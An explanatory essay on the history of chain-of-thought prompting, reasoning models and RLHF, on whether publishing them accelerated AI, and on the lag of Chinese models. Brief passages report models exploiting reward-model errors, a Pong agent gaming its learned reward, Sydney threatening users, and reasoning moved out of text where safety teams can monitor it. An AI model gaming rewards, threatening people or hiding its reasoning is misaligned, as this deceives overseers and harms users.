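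In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell credited both Robertson and KaryoKleptid, and proposed replacing the human guide with a general sentence that could be added to any question: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They published examples of this prompt but no test scores. In one example, GPT-3 was asked to square 3 and then square the result. It wrote out some steps but arrived at 27 instead of 81.

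In late 2021, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Google researchers, tested the idea on calculations and computer programs. The researchers had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", so a model adding 29 and 57 would first write that 9 plus 7 leaves 6 and carries 1. They mostly trained models to do this, but they also improved results just by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

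Wei and colleagues, also at Google, published their chain-of-thought paper the following month. One of them, Maarten Bosma, had also worked on the scratchpad paper. They wrote eight worked examples in ordinary English and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests, and they also tested common sense and simple puzzles. The technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than without it.

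In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dispensed with the examples and added only "Let's think step by step". These were the main gains:

| Group | Model | Test | Correct without steps | Correct with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, 137 billion parameters | Evaluating polynomials | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K, school maths problems | 18% | 57% |
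| Kojima and colleagues | A later version of GPT-3 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | A later version of GPT-3 | MultiArith, easier maths problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The PaLM result comes from a later version of the paper by Wei and colleagues, because Google only announced PaLM in April 2022. It narrowly beat the previous record of 55 per cent, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on maths problems and adding a second model to check the answers. This showed that a few lines of text in the prompt could do as much as a special training programme.

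### Whether the discoveries were independent

Five groups arrived at the technique within 22 months, but most of them knew of earlier work, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that somebody else would have found it. Reynolds and McDonell were building on what the players had found, Wei and colleagues cited both Reynolds and McDonell and the scratchpad paper, and Kojima's group started from Wei's paper. The players and the scratchpad team are the best candidates for separate discoveries, about 17 months apart. *NN Inner Monologue* also names EleutherAI as a rediscoverer. In an older line of research, Wang Ling and colleagues had trained a network in 2017 to explain its answers to algebra problems in words.

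If Google had withheld the January 2022 paper, the basic idea of chain-of-thought prompting would still have been public. Someone would have had to try it on ordinary word problems, but that required no model training and little money, so a delay of more than a year seems unlikely.

Kojima's group also tested the sentence that Reynolds and McDonell had proposed 15 months earlier, and it scored 72.2 per cent on MultiArith, not far below the group's own sentence. The group used a newer model than the one available in early 2021, so the older sentence might have done much worse when it came out, but nobody had published a measurement of it then.

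Google's paper brought the technique to a new audience, and later researchers treated the paper as its origin. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2022, credits Wei and colleagues with chain-of-thought prompting and mentions scratchpads as an earlier attempt. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also traces the first proposal to their paper. Gwern's directory has 19 items from 2021 and 38 from 2022, though it is one person's selection and the subject was growing anyway. Researchers soon improved the method. A Google team raised PaLM's GSM8K score to 74 per cent by having it answer each question many times and taking the most common answer.

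Wei and colleagues tested the method on standard problems that other groups were already competing to solve, and set a record on them, whereas the players had only screenshots. The memorable name was less important, since "scratchpad" was a good name too, but it probably helped by giving people something to search for and cite.

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that progress was drastically slower while only a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, and that laboratories began training models to reason in steps once the technique became public. If so, publicising a technique can speed up the whole field even when hobbyists already know it.

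The dates only partly support this. In July 2020 OpenAI was the only company known to have a general language model large enough to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, so most laboratories could not have used it even if they knew about it. OpenAI was also training GPT-3 on written solutions to maths problems by October 2021, three months before Google's paper. The paper more plausibly sped up research at Google and universities than at OpenAI.

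Andy Matuschak draws a different lesson in his notes on the technique. Because researchers learned of this ability 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, he argues that a company may be unable to measure what a model can do before releasing it. The delay also comes up in the debate about overhangs, though it was only seven weeks if one counts the players' discovery.

### From prompts to training

A prompt does not change a model's parameters. Developers build a reasoning model by training it to produce useful steps without a special prompt. Researchers published most of the necessary parts of this training method between 2022 and 2024.

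Eric Zelikman and colleagues took an early step in *STaR* (2022), only two months after Google's paper. Their method lets a model learn from its own reasoning:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it solve many other problems in the same way.
2. For each problem it gets wrong, give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
3. Train the model on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer.
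4. Repeat the process with the improved model.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the gains were comparable to those from training a model 30 times larger. The loop works only if the model can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to start, even on arithmetic. It also works badly on yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the right answer and then learn from bad reasoning.

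One remedy is to reward correct steps as well as correct answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of one model to grade another model's solutions. Some versions learned from a separate large grading model's grades for individual steps, and others only from a grade for the whole solution. The team then used each version to pick the best of 500 solutions to a problem. Those trained on step grades picked better solutions at every amount of training data the team tried.

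A model that judges reasoning steps is trained on labelled steps, and paying people to label them is expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, describes how Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, labels them automatically. A model completes the same partial solution several times, and the latest step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. For example, a step scores 0.75 if six out of eight attempts succeed.

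DeepSeek tested rewards for both answers and steps in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The paper also introduced a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

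Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The program then makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Many earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, but GRPO does not.

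### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and released an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on average, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, its previous leading model.

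OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, but it did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated the rewards. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, apart from a few full examples in the announcement. OpenAI cited competitive advantage and user experience among its reasons for hiding the full text, and said it might also want to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people.

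But OpenAI did publish two charts. One showed o1's AIME score rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute used to think about each problem. Neither chart had numbers on its compute axis, so rivals could not tell how much compute OpenAI had used. They could still see that longer training and longer thinking both improved the score, and that neither had obviously stopped doing so. In that respect the charts resembled the scaling laws of 2020, though they came without formulas.

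OpenAI could hardly have sold o1 while completely hiding that the model reasoned before answering. Customers could see it pause, and OpenAI told programmers how many hidden reasoning tokens it used and charged for them.

### How soon others matched it

Several developers announced reasoning models within months. The scores below are the companies' own figures for solving AIME problems at the first attempt:

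| Announced | Developer and model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | 45% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1 (full release in December) | 74% |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 53% |
| November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 50% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, o3 (released in April 2025) | 97% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 80% |
| January 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | 78% |

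DeepSeek beat o1-preview on this test after ten weeks and matched the full o1 after a little over four months. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, and xAI and Anthropic followed in February. R1 still scored slightly lower than o1 on a set of difficult science questions, and OpenAI had already announced the much stronger o3, so DeepSeek had matched a published result but was still behind OpenAI.

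The lag was much shorter than the 12 months between GPT-3 and the first publicly known model of the same kind. Cost explains part of the difference. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned its existing model, V3, into R1 cost about $294,000. V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million, and neither figure includes earlier experiments. A company that already had a strong model could therefore try many versions of this extra training quickly.

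The count also starts from the announcement of o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve school maths problems, and in July 2024 that it had become a reasoning project named Strawberry. If Q* was an early form of o1, OpenAI was ahead for at least ten months before it announced the model. As with GPT-3, OpenAI's lead was safer while the model was secret than after the announcement, when it withheld only the method.

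### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allowed almost any use, and a paper on how it had trained the model. It withheld the training data and the full training code. The paper's most surprising result concerned R1-Zero, an experimental version trained without human examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek started with V3 before any post-training and prompted it to write its reasoning and then its answer. It then applied GRPO with two simple rewards, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. A program could check the answers to maths problems and run code to see whether it worked.

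R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1 first on thousands of readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on about 800,000 selected answers, and finally with another round of reinforcement learning.

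DeepSeek also reported that it had tried rewarding individual steps and searching through a tree of possible solutions, and that neither method had worked well enough at scale. Many outsiders suspected these methods were behind o1, and a laboratory that read about R1 could skip the experiments. Moonshot reported success without either method in its paper on Kimi k1.5. Rewarding steps had looked promising in OpenAI's own 2023 paper, so published research could mislead as well as help anyone trying to guess how o1 worked.

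Within days of DeepSeek's disclosure, a small group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect of R1-Zero on a number game for less than $30. DeepSeek had also trained smaller open models on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. R1's answers were therefore more useful than its method to a group with little compute.

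### What came from prompting and what from reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's results allow a rough division of credit between prompting research and reinforcement learning. The model was instructed to reason before answering, which is the simplest form of chain-of-thought prompting. With that instruction it scored 15.6 per cent before reinforcement learning, which added another 55 points. Prompting research had shown that written steps help and had given developers a starting point from which a model would sometimes succeed and earn a reward, but not a way to make a model check its work over thousands of tokens.

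Reinforcement learning may also have added less new ability than the scores suggest. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given many attempts at each problem, base models solved as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning, or more. On this reading, the training mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Better base models matter too, as GPT-2's failure with STaR shows.

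Google's 2022 paper does not deserve most of the credit, or blame, for o1, because OpenAI had its own research on written solutions before it came out. OpenAI also got some of Google's expertise directly when Jason Wei, the paper's lead author, joined in 2023 and worked on o1.

### What secrecy achieved

OpenAI's secrecy did little to hold back well-funded competitors. They knew that the approach worked, they could read the earlier research, and DeepSeek had already built the algorithm it needed. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers by lengthening the chain of thought, which suggests that o1's success helped DeepSeek decide what to pursue. But DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1, so it might have reached R1 later without that help, though nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

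Hiding the reasoning text was more effective than hiding the method, because it made cheap copying harder. Google at first let users read the full reasoning of its experimental model. In early 2025 a Stanford-led group trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with reasoning taken from Google's model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. Google replaced the full reasoning with summaries that May. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but DeepSeek could not simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI did not show it. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although V3's web data contained some.

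Secrecy also mattered more to groups that could not afford to experiment. Universities had few good options until Chinese companies released the weights of their reasoning models, starting with QwQ in November 2024. After that, one company keeping its method private no longer made much difference to them. By August 2025 OpenAI had also released two open-weight reasoning models, and anyone who downloaded them could read their full reasoning.

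### Reasoning models in 2026

All the leading developers now train their models to reason, and research has moved on to tasks where a program cannot easily check the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes judges that give partial credit for parts of a question, and others that assess images and video. It also describes PRIME, which derives rewards for individual reasoning steps from final answers alone, so nobody has to label the steps.

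Researchers still disagree about what the written steps do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a finding that removing half of the reasoning barely hurts a model's performance, and some researchers object to calling the text reasoning. This complicates the explanation that Wei and colleagues gave in 2022. The text is still clearly valuable to a competitor, because small models improve so much when they train on it.

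OpenAI may be moving some of its models' reasoning out of the text. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) relayed a press report that the company's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. In the version that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in February 2025, a model runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Those calculations produce no text for a safety team to monitor or a rival to copy. If OpenAI's technique resembles the published one, it would be an example of open research helping the leading company.

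## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and ChatGPT

The researchers who developed RLHF were mainly trying to make AI safer. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose release on 30 November 2022 set off a rush of investment in language models. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had led much of the research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, publicly debated how much this safety work had sped up the race.

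### How RLHF works

Nobody can easily write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns such choices into training:

1. **Comparisons.** People see two or more outputs for the same task and pick the better one or rank them.
2. **Reward model.** A second network learns to give each output a score, so that the outputs people preferred score higher.
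3. **Reinforcement learning.** The original model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The reward model's scores stand for probabilities:

chance that people prefer A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

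A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them by writing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from where it started:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

The constant β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer loses 0.3 points.

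Language model developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers people have written. Much of the argument between Christiano and Habryka was about how good a chatbot could get from imitation alone.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described how to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games using human judgements. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. After 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips without anyone having written a formula for a good backflip. Other researchers had used the same basic approach on simpler problems since about 2012. Christiano's group made it cheap enough for large networks by asking people about less than 1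 per cent of what the system did. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing.

The paper cited safety as a reason for the work. A system that learns from a badly chosen formula may satisfy the formula without doing what the people who wrote it wanted. RLHF could go wrong in a similar way. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

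Christiano tried the method on recurrent language models in mid-2017, but the results were too poor to pursue. OpenAI got it working on transformers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which described the resulting summarisers as "smart copiers". The summarisers copied whole sentences from the original text, partly because the people comparing summaries liked that.

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and trained their labellers more carefully. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. The team published nearly 65,000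 of its labellers' comparisons for others to use.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred answers from the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

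The small model was not more capable in general. GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked, for instance by responding to a request for a story with more requests for stories, and even a weak model that tried to answer seemed better. The largest InstructGPT model had the same number of parameters as GPT-3, so comparisons with it say more about the training:

| Rival to the largest InstructGPT model | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
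|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0, a public collection of language tasks | 79% |

Training the largest model with RLHF took less than 2 per cent of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that improving existing models this way was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers. Readers could easily see the commercial value. A short blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the paper even to people who cared only about capabilities.

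### A modest technical step with a huge audience

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model in the same way as InstructGPT, apart from some differences in the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The announcement compared how the two models replied to a prompt about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

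The people who built ChatGPT did not expect it to be so popular. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT did about as well as earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. He could not explain why ChatGPT had become so popular.

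ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, according to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. OpenAI had to move some of the load onto the supercomputer it used for training, and it temporarily gave work on its next models lower priority. Within three months OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and Heaven described a new gold rush among companies and investors.

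Keeping the RLHF papers secret would not have delayed ChatGPT, because OpenAI had done the research itself. At most, publication helped other companies follow, and DeepMind knew the method from the start because some of its researchers had worked on the 2017 paper. Christiano and Habryka were therefore arguing mostly about whether anyone should have done the research, rather than whether OpenAI should have published it.

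### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Habryka, the commenter who guessed that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that new products explained about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. For his guess to be right, ChatGPT would have to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

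Christiano at first thought the figure was far too high. He argued that if every important event in AI had an effect that large, the effects would add up to much more than the actual variation in investment. He conceded after learning how broadly Habryka defined investment, and then corrected his own argument by noting that the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

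They still disagreed about how much time the money would save. An extra $10 billion is 5 per cent of $200 billion and 2 per cent of $500 billion. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring general human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not explain how he reached this estimate, but a crude calculation gives a similar answer. If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2 to 5 per cent more for a year would add 7 to 18 days of progress, or 4 to 9 days if progress grew only with the square root of spending.

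| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Accepts $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Value of this money compared with other AI investment | No adjustment | 3–5 times as much |
| Time by which releasing ChatGPT brought human-level AI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

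Habryka's estimate depends mostly on his multiplier of three to five. He reasoned that ChatGPT's success drew money towards companies trying to build human-level AI, while much other AI investment goes into applications that hardly advance it. Applying the multiplier to Christiano's one to two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more drastically. He said he was very uncertain about the multiplier, which rested on an old guess of his that a dollar spent on applications speeds up progress towards human-level AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on it.

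The result also depends on the assumed total. Another forum user doubted that the big companies could spend so much so quickly, and guessed $50 billion for them combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies brings the total to $150 billion. ChatGPT's share would then be about 7 per cent, and the proportional calculation would give three and a half weeks before any multiplier.

None of these calculations properly accounts for the companies that ChatGPT drew into the race. Habryka worried more about their entry than about the weeks of acceleration, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. Somebody replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Estimating a percentage of investment cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how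 governments and companies behave.

Christiano's best-known estimate is that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 cut the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. It doesn't separate out the effect of publishing that work. He guessed that the work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, and three-tenths of a per cent of three years is about three days. He called this a wild guess and acknowledged that it was a large effect for one person.

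### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

Habryka saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano attributed the impression ChatGPT made to the better underlying model, the chat format and the free public website. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have made nearly the same impression. He argued that many people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and that some product was going to show them soon.

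OpenAI's experiment only partly supports Christiano's view. People preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-trained model 73 per cent of the time, but the comparison favours RLHF because InstructGPT was trained on human rankings as well as the written answers. With the same amount of human work, imitation might have come closer.

Another comparison is between two of OpenAI's commercial models. text-davinci-002, which customers used for much of 2022, was trained to imitate outputs that people rated highly. text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between them. One forum user, however, had found conversations with the older model unimpressive, then noticed a large improvement on the day ChatGPT came out. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, so the difference cannot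 be confidently attributed to RLHF.

RLHF and the chat website reached the public at almost the same time, because the leading model on sale for most of 2022 had not been trained with the full RLHF method. This timing also weakens the argument for crediting the website, which is that RLHF had been on sale since InstructGPT and only the website was new in November 2022.

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found better evidence in the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened users, and Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. Gwern added that ordinary tests can miss such a difference because they do not measure how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

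The inference is shaky, because a new model can behave badly even if its developer used RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the imitation training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier imitation-trained models did not. Sydney could also search the web, and it ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. Schulman later told Patel that OpenAI's first versions of GPT-4 also gave some "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they had been through its reinforcement learning process for following instructions.

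In May 2024, Patel also asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman's opinion on this is probably the most informed. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would have fallen short. Several rounds, with people correcting the model's own outputs each time, could have come "pretty close", though this would have taken real work. He also thought that adding a chat window to OpenAI's previous RLHF model would have come fairly close, although that model was less accurate about the limits of its knowledge.

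His answer suggests that reinforcement learning was not essential, as Christiano argued, but that the easy substitute would have been worse, as Habryka argued. A company without RLHF could probably have built a popular chatbot in 2022 or 2023, but making it reliable would have taken more effort. Habryka seems to overstate RLHF's importance when he claims it deserves at least half the credit, and Christiano seems to understate it when he says it hardly mattered.

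### Whether others would have built it

Christiano always expected somebody to use RLHF eventually, and thought this became more certain as models improved. He argued that OpenAI worked on it before it was worth much money, and that others would have done so once it was. He named Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3, as someone who would have built RLHF or something equally good.

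Habryka did not accept Schulman as an example, because Schulman shared Christiano's concern for safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted an example of a laboratory with no connection to Christiano using RLHF, but could find only Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT's release. But one of the project's leaders, Geoffrey Irving, had run OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, so Sparrow does not meet Habryka's standard either.

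Google is a better example for Habryka's side. It had LaMDA and plenty of money, and RLHF had been public for years, but Google had not put the version of LaMDA that Pichai saw through full RLHF training.

Researchers with no link to OpenAI were also able to use the basic method, but none of them had applied it to a large general-purpose model. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues, a university group that Stiennon and colleagues cite, trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then used reinforcement learning to produce better ones. Others had used human feedback for translation and dialogue.

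Conjecture replied to Christiano in February 2023 that researchers should not assume others will soon do what seems obvious to them. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so easy improvements could go unused. This fits Christiano's own account that most researchers he spoke to in 2017 thought training on human judgements was impractical. Chain-of-thought prompting and Baidu's learning curves also went unused for long periods after their discovery.

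Conjecture also argued that a small early step has large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential for a time. This argument confuses a growing gap in ability with a growing amount of time saved. Suppose that AI's abilities double every year and a discovery improves them by 5 per cent. The gap in ability keeps growing, but every later level arrives about 26 days sooner. The time saved grows only if the discovery also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors. RLHF may have had that effect, but exponential progress alone does not imply it.

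Its last point is harder to dismiss. If every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration because somebody else would have caused it, the accelerations add up. If a hundred people each bring dangerous AI forward by three days, together they bring it forward by ten months. The total is smaller if others would have done the same work soon afterwards, but each researcher has an interest in believing this.

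If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the people who developed it first also deserve less credit for any benefit. One forum user told Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, his safety work had achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, whether the effects are good or bad. He had wanted RLHF working early because more ambitious safety methods also rely on learning from human judgements, and because researchers cannot study how RLHF fails until somebody builds it. He also argued that holding it back would have created an overhang.

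But Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up work needed stronger models than he had expected. He had hoped that methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers would start working with models of about seven billion parameters, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. OpenAI's safety researchers would therefore have lost less than he had thought by leaving RLHF to others for a while. He thought the best argument against his group was its role in training larger language models, which he believed had sped up AI more than RLHF had.

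### Methods that came later

Later research shows that developers can do without parts of RLHF. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* proposed having people write criticism of a model's answer instead of choosing between answers. The model writes several revisions, a scoring program picks the one that best follows the criticism, and the model learns to imitate it. The method uses no reinforcement learning, and its summaries were about as good as human ones.

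Other researchers kept the human feedback and removed the reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists some of these methods. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, adjusts the language model directly so that preferred answers become more likely than rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, from 2024, needs only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad, rather than a comparison between answers.

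Imitation alone also worked better than many people expected. In May 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People found its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, 65 per cent of the time. Stanford's Alpaca was also trained by imitation, but it copied answers from text-davinci-003, so it benefited indirectly from RLHF.

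These results support Christiano's view that a company could have made a good chatbot in other ways, but they are weaker evidence that one would have done so in 2022. Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula for modelling human choices as RLHF, and its inventors were trying to simplify a method that OpenAI had already shown to be worth using. Zhou's group knew from ChatGPT what a good assistant looked like. Without RLHF, researchers would have had to discover that a small amount of human guidance could make a language model much more useful before they looked for the most efficient way to provide it.

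## Whether open Western papers narrowed China's gap

Since 2023 the best Chinese language models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Open publication may have helped keep the gap this small, since Chinese researchers could read the papers on the transformer, scaling laws and RLHF as easily as American researchers could. But Chinese companies also had skilled researchers, some foreign chips, downloadable Western models and access to American chatbots. American laboratories began to keep their methods secret in 2023, and the gap has not clearly widened since.

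### How far behind Chinese models are

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating a difference of up to one point as a tie. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 126. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months, the longest in the series. The shortest lag was four months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147. The lag was therefore about eight months, and it would keep growing until a Chinese model passed o3.

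China's gap can look larger in points than in months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so comparing open and closed models gives a rough measure of the gap in 2026. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points since January, which it put at four months. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two figures differ because a new American model can widen the gap by several points overnight, while the lag in months grows only one day at a time.

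A US government testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026. It treats models as students sitting an exam:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. It uses the same formula that RLHF uses for people's preferences, so a model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then fitted trend lines to the leading models of both countries, which were roughly eight months apart.

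DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A university's maths contest for school students | 96% | 96% |
| Difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% |

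Developers can prepare a model for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, so private tests probably measure its ability better. CAISI, an American agency, is not a neutral judge of this race, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI then gave K3 a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi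 K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

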